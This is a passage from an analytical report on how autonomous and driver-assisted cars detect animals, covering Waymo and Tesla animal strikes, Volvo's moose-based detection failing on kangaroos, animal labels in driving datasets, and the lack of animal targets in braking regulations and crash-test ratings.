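- In Austin in September 2025, a Waymo on a narrow street hit what seemed to be a cat that had come out from behind a parked car. Waymo's account, also on Platform Aeronaut, does not mention braking.
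- In Los Angeles in May 2026, a domestic animal ran into an intersection in daylight. The Waymo, which Platform Aeronaut lists at 28 mph (45 km/h), slowed for it but there was still a collision.
- In San Francisco in November 2025, a Waymo hit a domestic animal in its lane at 20 mph (32 km/h). The copy on Platform Aeronaut gives no direction of approach.

The Waymos that slowed before hitting animals in San Francisco and Los Angeles had evidently detected something. Whether a better system could have avoided those collisions depends on when each animal came into view, which Waymo did not say in its accounts of the dog hit in June and the cat hit in Austin. Waymo gave more detail about a collision with a child who ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica in January 2026. It reported the car's speed before braking (17 mph), the speed at impact (under 6 mph) and its own model's estimate of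 the impact speed with an attentive human driver (14 mph). Outsiders could begin to judge how well the cars do if Waymo published the same three figures for each animal strike.

In the best-known case, the car was pulling away from a stop, so stopping distance was not the problem. In late 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. A report on Platform Aeronaut, which matches press accounts of his death, describes a car waiting at a pickup point with a cat underneath it. A pedestrian crouched and reached for the cat, which moved further under the car. When the pedestrian stepped back, the car drove off and its rear right tyre hit the cat. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). They may be right, since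 a person crouching at the bumper is an obvious cue, but plenty of drivers have also run over cats asleep under their cars. To avoid this, the software has to keep track of an animal that went under the car and did not come out, even when no sensor can detect it.

Other companies' records are sparser. In Austin, a car from Avride, which develops automated driving, ran over a nesting duck, and a resident said it did not slow down. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a person was apparently in the driver's seat. Avride denied the resident's claim that the car had also run a stop sign, and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the park.

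Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with cars that rely on cameras. On 3 October 2026, when the company moved the closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main problem still to solve was not running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) points out that Musk did not say the 11 p.m. limit depended on solving this problem, although Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* gives it as the reason the service stops at night. Potter's article also connects the problem to an NHTSA investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility. According to OKDIARIO, that investigation concerns Tesla's supervised system, where a driver stays responsible, and the regulator's letter does not mention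 animals.

Nine days later, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*). Musk is a competitor, so his remark is not evidence of how often Waymo's cars hit pets. Tesla has also driven too few driverless miles to claim a better record. Zecar puts Tesla's total at 380,000 miles, over which its cars would hit an average of about 0.25 animals even if they hit them ten times as often as Waymo's.

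### Tesla's supervised system and kangaroos

No driverless service had started in Australia by October 2026, and Waymo had given techAU no date for one. Australian experience with kangaroos therefore comes from driver assistance, mainly Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires the driver to watch the road and take over when needed. In Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027*, Tesla says its cars have driven over 160 million km with the system on in Australia and New Zealand since September 2025. Some of those drivers must have met kangaroos, but a search found no published count of kangaroos hit or avoided, or of the times a driver had to step in.

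The most extensive independent test in Australia does not fill the gap, because the article describing it, *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026), does not mention animals. Zheng and his colleagues at the University of Queensland drove a Tesla Model Y with the system every day for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 safety-critical events and intervened on every trip. The car weaved on a small bridge, misread school-zone speed limits and had trouble with railway crossings, merging lanes and roundabouts. It may have met no animals or handled them well, or Zheng may have left them out of a short article. He does write that most of the problems were everyday situations, and meeting a kangaroo is an everyday situation on many Queensland roads, though less so in the middle of Brisbane.

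The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mixed. CleanTechnica's *Can Tesla Autopilot Detect a Hopping Kangaroo* (2021) describes a car on Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, that stopped for a small kangaroo and moved off after it hopped away. Another driver's car did not stop in time, and the collision broke a headlight. Teslarati's *Tesla’s FSD Supervised prevented this family from hitting a deer* reports that a family in Canada posted a video of the supervised system braking at 110 km/h for a deer the driver had not seen. People are more likely to post a dramatic save than an uneventful drive or a minor collision, so a collection of such videos would make the system look better than it is. Tesla promised better interpretation of small animals in its June 2026 software update for Australia, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla FSD, Australia’s best-selling car now wants to drive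 itself* (2026), which cites no test results.

Autofile's *Driverless car crashes into fake kangaroo* (2024) describes a demonstration staged for the press in Adelaide. The car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to a stuffed kangaroo standing in its path, and the car hit it at about 40 km/h. The second attempt succeeded. The braking distance at that speed is only 8 metres, so the car had ample room to stop, and it had no movement to predict because the dummy was stationary. The fault must have been in detecting the dummy or in deciding to brake for it.

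## Which animals count: class lists, tests and markets

Whether a car brakes for a kangaroo in plain view, with ample room to stop, depends largely on its object classes and which animals engineers included in each. A class list unintentionally comes to reflect one region's animals through separate choices about what to film, how to label it, how to test the system and where to sell it. Volvo made all of these choices for its Large Animal Detection system.

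### From one country's collisions to an object class

Volvo started with the collisions in its home market. In 2013, Swedish drivers were reporting about 47,000 animal collisions a year, according to GoAuto. Most of the animals they hit are roe deer, but Magnusson looked at which collisions kill people and so focused on moose. The World Economic Forum also attributes Volvo's function to Sweden's moose collisions. Volvo's starting list was therefore narrower than the range of animals on Swedish roads.

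Volvo chose which animals to film based on those collisions. Its team studied moose, deer, reindeer, horses and cows, which all live in Sweden and stand on four legs with a roughly level back.

Volvo's manual groups all these animals under one label, "large animals". When training pictures of different species share a label, the detector outputs only that label, so neither a brake engineer nor the driver can tell from it which species the pictures included.

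A test on the same species will not reveal the limit either. Suppose a detector finds 95% of moose, deer and horses but only 20% of kangaroos. On a test set with one kangaroo in every hundred animals, its overall recall is 94%. If kangaroos make up 84% of the animals, as they do in NRMA Insurance's claims, the same detector's recall is 32%.

Volvo sold the function abroad with nearly the same description. A driver in Malaysia might reasonably take "large animals" to include a tapir or an elephant, and would find nothing in the manual to correct that.

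Grumert and Nusia (2023) write that wild boar, fallow deer and red deer are spreading in Sweden and that their growing numbers add to wildlife collisions. Wild boar are low and short-legged, so a class that Volvo built around moose may suit Swedish roads less well over time.

### Animals in the public driving datasets

Car makers rarely publish their training data, but researchers share datasets of labelled driving scenes and use them to compare detectors. The best-known datasets come from a few countries, and most were recorded in cities.

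| Dataset | Where the pictures come from | How it labels animals |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | No animal class |
| Cityscapes | Mostly German cities | No separate class; a catch-all class for movable things covers them |
| BDD100K | US cities | No animal among its ten detection classes |
| Waymo Open | US cities | No animal among its 3D boxes; a later set of pixel labels has "bird" and "ground animal" |
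| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | One class, "animal" |
| Argoverse 2 | Six US cities | "Dog", and "animal" for other species |
| Levering and colleagues | British and Irish photographs, and the web | One class, "animal on road" |
| AniDriveQA | Web videos | Individual species |

The animal class in nuScenes covers cats, rats, dogs, deer and birds. It has fewer than 1,000 of the dataset's roughly 1.2 million boxes, and the animals in them average about half a metre in height, so most are probably dogs or animals of similar size. The official nuScenes detection test scores ten classes, none of them animals. The Argoverse 2 test scores dogs but not the dataset's general animal class, so neither test measures whether a detector can find deer.

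Levering and colleagues define an animal on the road broadly, as any animal, living or dead, on or close to the driving surface, but their animal class is still regional. Of its 1,321 images, 708 came from the British Geograph photographs, through a search that named no species except cows and sheep. To reduce geographic bias, the researchers also translated their web searches into Dutch, Croatian, Farsi, Mandarin and Slovak, but those searches supplied only 79 of the animal images, or 6%.

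The word "animal" can mean mostly dogs in one dataset and mostly farm animals in another. A good score on either is little evidence that a detector can recognize kangaroos, and none of the six datasets recorded from cars comes from Australia. This gap matters less for a car maker with its own recordings than for academic research, but it affects which failures researchers notice. If an animal has no label, the test counts it as background, and a detector loses no points for ignoring it.

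### What the official braking tests include

Official tests could correct a narrow class list if they included animals. UN Regulation 152 sets international requirements for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles. The original text, published by the UN commission UNECE, covers collisions with a passenger car ahead and with a pedestrian. *UN R152* (2020), from WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle rules, records a later proposal, since adopted, that added bicycles. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) lists the same three types of collision. The United States has its own rule, in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA's changes in November 2024, made in response to petitions, concerned warning signals, a pedestrian test and some wording.

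Consumer programmes go further than the rules. They give new cars star ratings that buyers and advertisers use. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines 21 types of collision. Its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP, has tested braking for cars, pedestrians and cyclists since 2018 and added motorcycles in 2023, according to *What's New from 2023* (2023).

| Rule or rating | Where | What the car must brake for |
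|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | Countries that apply it | Cars, pedestrians, bicycles |
| Australian Design Rule 98/02 | Australia | Cars, pedestrians, bicycles |
| US safety standard 127 | United States | Vehicles ahead, pedestrians |
| Euro NCAP | Europe | Cars, adults and children on foot, bicyclists, motorcyclists |
| ANCAP | Australia and New Zealand | Cars, adults and children on foot, bicyclists, motorcyclists |

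None of these test programmes has an animal target. Australia's target list matches Europe's partly because the programmes share material. ANCAP's *Test Protocol* (2024) reproduces some content with Euro NCAP's permission.

The choice of test targets seems to affect what car makers promise. Euro NCAP's protocol includes an adult who runs across from the far side, a child who runs out from behind an obstruction, and an adult who walks ahead of the car with their back to it. Volvo's manual listed no limits for pedestrians who run or face away, but it excluded animals that do either. A maker would lose points for failing to brake for a running person but not for a running moose. Another likely cause is that engineers have far more pictures of people than of moose.

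*ANCAP's Testing of Active Safety Features* (Deylen, 2024) explains that ANCAP also limits a car's overall star rating to its worst area of assessment. A maker short of five stars gains by improving that area, but none of the areas covers kangaroos. Makers also have a reason for caution, because UNECE's text says that false warnings and false braking should not lead drivers to switch the system off. A maker whose cars brake more readily for animals accepts more of that risk and gets no credit for the animals saved.

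Volvo, and Mercedes-Benz before it, introduced animal detection even though no official test covered it. Adding it costs less now that the brakes and sensors are already in the car. *Man or Moose?* reports that 20 car makers agreed in March 2016 to make automatic emergency braking standard on almost all new US cars by September 2022. Once that braking is standard, a maker that leaves out animals mainly saves the cost of filming, labelling and testing. But without an official target, each maker chooses the species and measures its own results. Buyers have no score for comparing two cars, and Volvo's claims about moose are as hard to check as its statements about kangaroos.

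### Sweden's attempt to add large animals

Sweden has tried to bring animals into the UN rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking for Category M1/N1 Vehicles*, an index of documents from the UN group on the subject, lists a Swedish paper, *Automated braking detection of large animals*, dated 30 March 2017, three months before Pickett's interview. Two more Swedish papers, including one on fatal collisions between cars and moose, followed in December 2020, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152*. The associations of car makers and parts suppliers filed their own position on large animals 12 days later.

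The group reports to GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles. At GRVA's ninth session, in early 2021, the European Commission's expert asked whether Sweden had more information on detecting big animals. Sweden's expert answered that the matter needed further thought. GRVA agreed that it was not a high priority but should be discussed further.

The same group made more progress on bicycles than on large animals. Its members were working on car-to-bicycle proposals by February 2020 and had a formal amendment ready by the end of that year. They had a standard dummy bicyclist to test with, but there was no equivalent for large animals.

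Deylen, an engineer at ANCAP, explains that a test target has to look realistic to every sensor. The dummy car has printed windows and a metal film inside that returns the right radar echo. The pedestrian dummy's proportions come from a large database of human measurements, and its gait from video of people walking. Its infrared reflection has to match that of skin, hair and clothes, and vary correctly as it moves. A kangaroo target would need equivalent measurements of fur and hopping, and someone would have to decide whether it represents a 25 kg female or an 80 kg male.

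A Swedish research project on testing driver assistance has made some progress on a test method for large animals such as moose. Vinnova's *Final report, A-TEAM phase 2b* puts this method at level 2 on the nine-level scale of technology readiness, which means a formulated concept. The project's method for a left turn across oncoming traffic reached level 6, a demonstration in realistic conditions. Engineers have also driven cars into a moose dummy at 70 km/h to study the damage, but a dummy designed for crash tests does not have to look like a moose to a camera.

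The low priority is defensible if judged by human deaths. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* summarises a Finnish analysis of fatal crashes from 2018 to 2023 that involved cars with automatic emergency braking. Of the 75 crashes, two involved a car without large animal detection and seven involved one without crossing traffic detection. Finland has many moose, so the share involving a lack of large animal detection is probably no higher in most countries. But a count of human deaths leaves out injuries, repair bills and harm to the animals. It may also miss some crashes in which the driver swerved. GoAuto cites an Australian study covering 1990 to 1997 in which 42% of deaths in animal-related crashes involved evasive action.

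A new UN group began revising the rule in April 2026 and is due to finish the text by September 2028. Its terms of reference include pedestrians at night, higher speeds and false activations, but not animals. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of notes from a meeting in Tokyo records a consensus that night tests with pedestrians are a priority. Those tests could also help animals, because a sensor that finds a person beyond the headlights will often find a deer too. The car would still need a class for deer, or a rule for braking for objects that fit no class.

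If the group did add a large animal and chose a moose, the test would reward makers for detecting moose. A car that passed could then be sold in Australia with an official result for "large animals" without having been tested on a kangaroo. Testing several shapes, or letting ANCAP use a kangaroo target, would avoid this. Deylen says Australian marsupials are "incredibly hard to detect" for today's common systems but "not impossible", though he does not propose a target.

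### Volvo's Large Animal Alert

The availability of animal-warning functions can differ by market, as with Volvo's Large Animal Alert. Volvo Cars announced the function on 26 August 2026. It warns drivers when another car has detected a large animal on or near the road ahead, whereas Volvo's Large Animal Detection watches the road in front of the driver's own car and can brake. Volvo says the alert data can also reach other brands' cars and national traffic centres through a European data-sharing scheme.

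According to the small print, the alert is available only on the EX60, EX90 and ES90 in Europe, the United States and Canada. Volvo gives no reason for excluding Australia, but the same limit applies to the update's three other alerts, which cover roadworks, accidents, and pedestrians and cyclists near highways. Australia's exclusion is therefore not evidence that Volvo's detector fails on kangaroos. Volvo also does not say which species count as large animals, so it is unclear whether the class has changed since the S90.

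The alert could help because a single car may first see an animal too late to stop. But another equipped car has to pass first and recognise the animal. Grumert and Nusia write that more than half of Sweden's wildlife collisions happen on roads with at least 4,000 vehicles a day and speed limits above 80 km/h. At 4,000 a day, about 14 vehicles pass in five minutes. If one in 50 could detect and report animals, the chance that such a car passed a moose standing on the verge for five minutes would be about one in four. The chance would be lower at night. If an animal bolted from the trees, earlier cars would have nothing to report.

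### Would local filming be enough?

Abrahamsson and McCann treated the kangaroo as an animal missing from the system's list, which local work would add. Abrahamsson told GoAuto that Sweden and Australia had "much in common" because a moose is a serious threat on the road and "even bigger than a kangaroo". On that view, a system that handles moose needs only calibration to handle kangaroos.

The research on recognition partly supports him, since detectors have learned to find kangaroos. The comparison by size is less convincing, because a smaller animal is harder for both camera and radar to detect. Pictures alone also wouldn't correct a distance that the software calculates from a hopping animal's feet.

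Volvo has not announced a product, though one would have been likely within a few years of Tidbinbilla if filming had been the only obstacle. The problem may have been harder than McCann thought, or the company may have lost interest.

The cost per car gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. Suppose a kangaroo project costs $10 million and Volvo recovers it over five years of sales. If the function is useful only in Australia and the company sells 10,000 cars a year there, it costs $200 a car. A function with the same budget that helps buyers everywhere, spread over 700,000 cars a year, costs less than $3 a car. These figures are illustrative, but a difference this large can leave an ordinary data gap open for a long time in a small market. The missing pictures would then result from a commercial decision, which a test or a rule could change but better software would not.

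Tesla's customer cars in Australia have probably recorded many kangaroos. If Tesla published how often its cars detected them by day and by night, outsiders could partially check how much local data from customers' driving helps, without a separate research trip.

### Was "large animal" ever a general class?

The training pictures and the manual suggest that the class was closer to "four-legged animal, seen from the side, standing or walking" than to any big animal, as its name implies. On this account, Volvo's class happened to work for most of the animals on its home roads. The problem extended beyond one missing species and would recur in every region with differently shaped animals.

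The evidence fits this account for kangaroos, but it does not show that the animals of every new region are equally hard to detect. A kudu or a cow looks much like a deer from the side, so a detector trained on one might find the others. A camel, with its longer legs and hump, and an emu, with two legs, look less like a deer. How well a "large animal" class covers species missing from the training data is a guess until someone tests transfer between species on road footage.

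Classes that group animals by height, mass and way of moving would be more useful to a braking system than classes based on biological family. Li and colleagues took their extra cassowary labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and these labels covered similar flightless birds. A kangaroo's relatives, however, include koalas and wombats, which differ from it in size, shape and speed. A kangaroo could share a class with a wallaby, though the sizes within it would vary widely, and a wombat would go with other low, heavy animals.

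Engineers would still have to check groups based on body and movement in each market, but they could look for animals that fit none of the groups instead of considering every species missing from a list. In Australia, it would have been obvious before the tests at Tidbinbilla that kangaroos did not fit.

Newer detectors that match pictures to text weaken the case for a fixed list, because an engineer can add the word "kangaroo" without redesigning the software. But the model Li and colleagues used still performed poorly on cassowaries, so the same regional imbalance can return through training pictures from the web.

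### Detecting something solid

A car might avoid the question of which animals to recognize by braking for anything solid in its lane, an approach called class-independent obstacle detection. Levering and colleagues describe earlier systems that either used lidar to define the driving surface and looked for points that did not fit it, or used a camera to find the edges of the drivable area. Neither method identified the obstacle.

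Lidar should detect a kangaroo on the road even if the training data contained none. If its beams are 0.1° apart horizontally and vertically, the points are about 10 centimetres apart at 60 metres. Viewed from the side at that distance, a kangaroo that fills half of a rectangle 1.5 metres long and 1 metre high would return about 70 points. From the front it would return perhaps 30. An older sensor with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically would get about eight points from the side, which is close to the minimum for reliable detection, and dark fur could reduce the number further.

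Published results do not yet confirm this for animals. A search found no lidar test that reported how often a class-independent method detected live animals from a moving car. The kangaroo study closest to such a test used depth images, but its network was trained to recognize kangaroos.

Camera methods have benchmarks that include animals, though their main scores do not separate them from other objects:

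- SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, tests whether software can mark the pixels of objects that do not belong to the usual classes of a street scene. One part has 100 photographs with unusual objects, including animals, anywhere in the scene. The other concentrates on obstacles on the road itself.
- CODA, from 2022, has 1,500 driving scenes with objects that standard training data rarely contain. Detectors trained on the usual driving datasets had a mean recall of at most 12.8% on them, averaged over several strictness levels.
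- COOOL, from 2024, uses more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards such as animals and debris. Entrants have to identify the hazard and describe it, so the benchmark could in principle separate finding an animal from naming it.

CODA shows the risk of fixed class lists, since detectors missed most objects outside theirs. But animals probably make up only a small part of CODA and of CODA-LM, which builds on the same collection, so a method could do well on cones and carts and still miss a well-camouflaged animal. The photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan are also easier in one respect, because people took and shared them to show something unusual.

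Deciding where a car should look for obstacles is a bigger problem than detecting their shapes. On bare asphalt, almost anything that rises 30 centimetres above the surface is worth braking for. On the verge, grass, shrubs, posts and signs reach that height every few metres, and a car that treated them all as obstacles would never get up to speed. Class-independent detection is therefore most useful inside the lane. It can handle a kangaroo standing there, probably including the stuffed one in Adelaide. But if a kangaroo is about to cross, waiting until the animal reaches the lane wastes time the car needs to respond.

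Software can track a moving cluster of points without classifying it, and a car should react to any object heading for its lane at 6 metres per second. A stationary object gives no such clue. Suppose something 1.2 metres high stands 6 metres from the path of a car doing 100 km/h, which covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. In that time a post stays where it is, and a cow walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.7 metres and is still outside the path. A kangaroo moving at 6 metres per second reaches the path in one second. To slow down for the kangaroo but not for the post, the car has to identify the object while it is standing still.

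| Decision | If the car knows only that something solid is there | What the kind of animal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for an object standing in the lane | Usually enough | Little |
| Brake for an object moving towards the lane | Enough if the software can track it | Likely speed and changes of direction |
| Slow down for an object standing on the verge | Not enough | Whether it could move, and how fast |
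| Choose how hard to brake with traffic behind | Gives size but not mass | How dangerous the impact would be |

Mass matters for the last decision because an empty cardboard box can be as big as a kangaroo. Magnusson's plastic bag raises the same problem, although lidar or radar can rule out some light objects that a camera cannot. Knowing the species also helps after the first animal has crossed, because deer and kangaroos often travel in groups and the car can stay slow and watch the verge for the next one.

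An incomplete class list would do less harm if the car combined the two kinds of detection. The car would brake for any solid object in its lane and use animal classes to decide when to slow for animals on the verge. It would not slow early for an unfamiliar animal, but it would still brake if the animal were in its lane. The maker could state in each market's manual which animals the car slows for early, so that drivers in Australia would know whether it does so for kangaroos or only brakes in an emergency.
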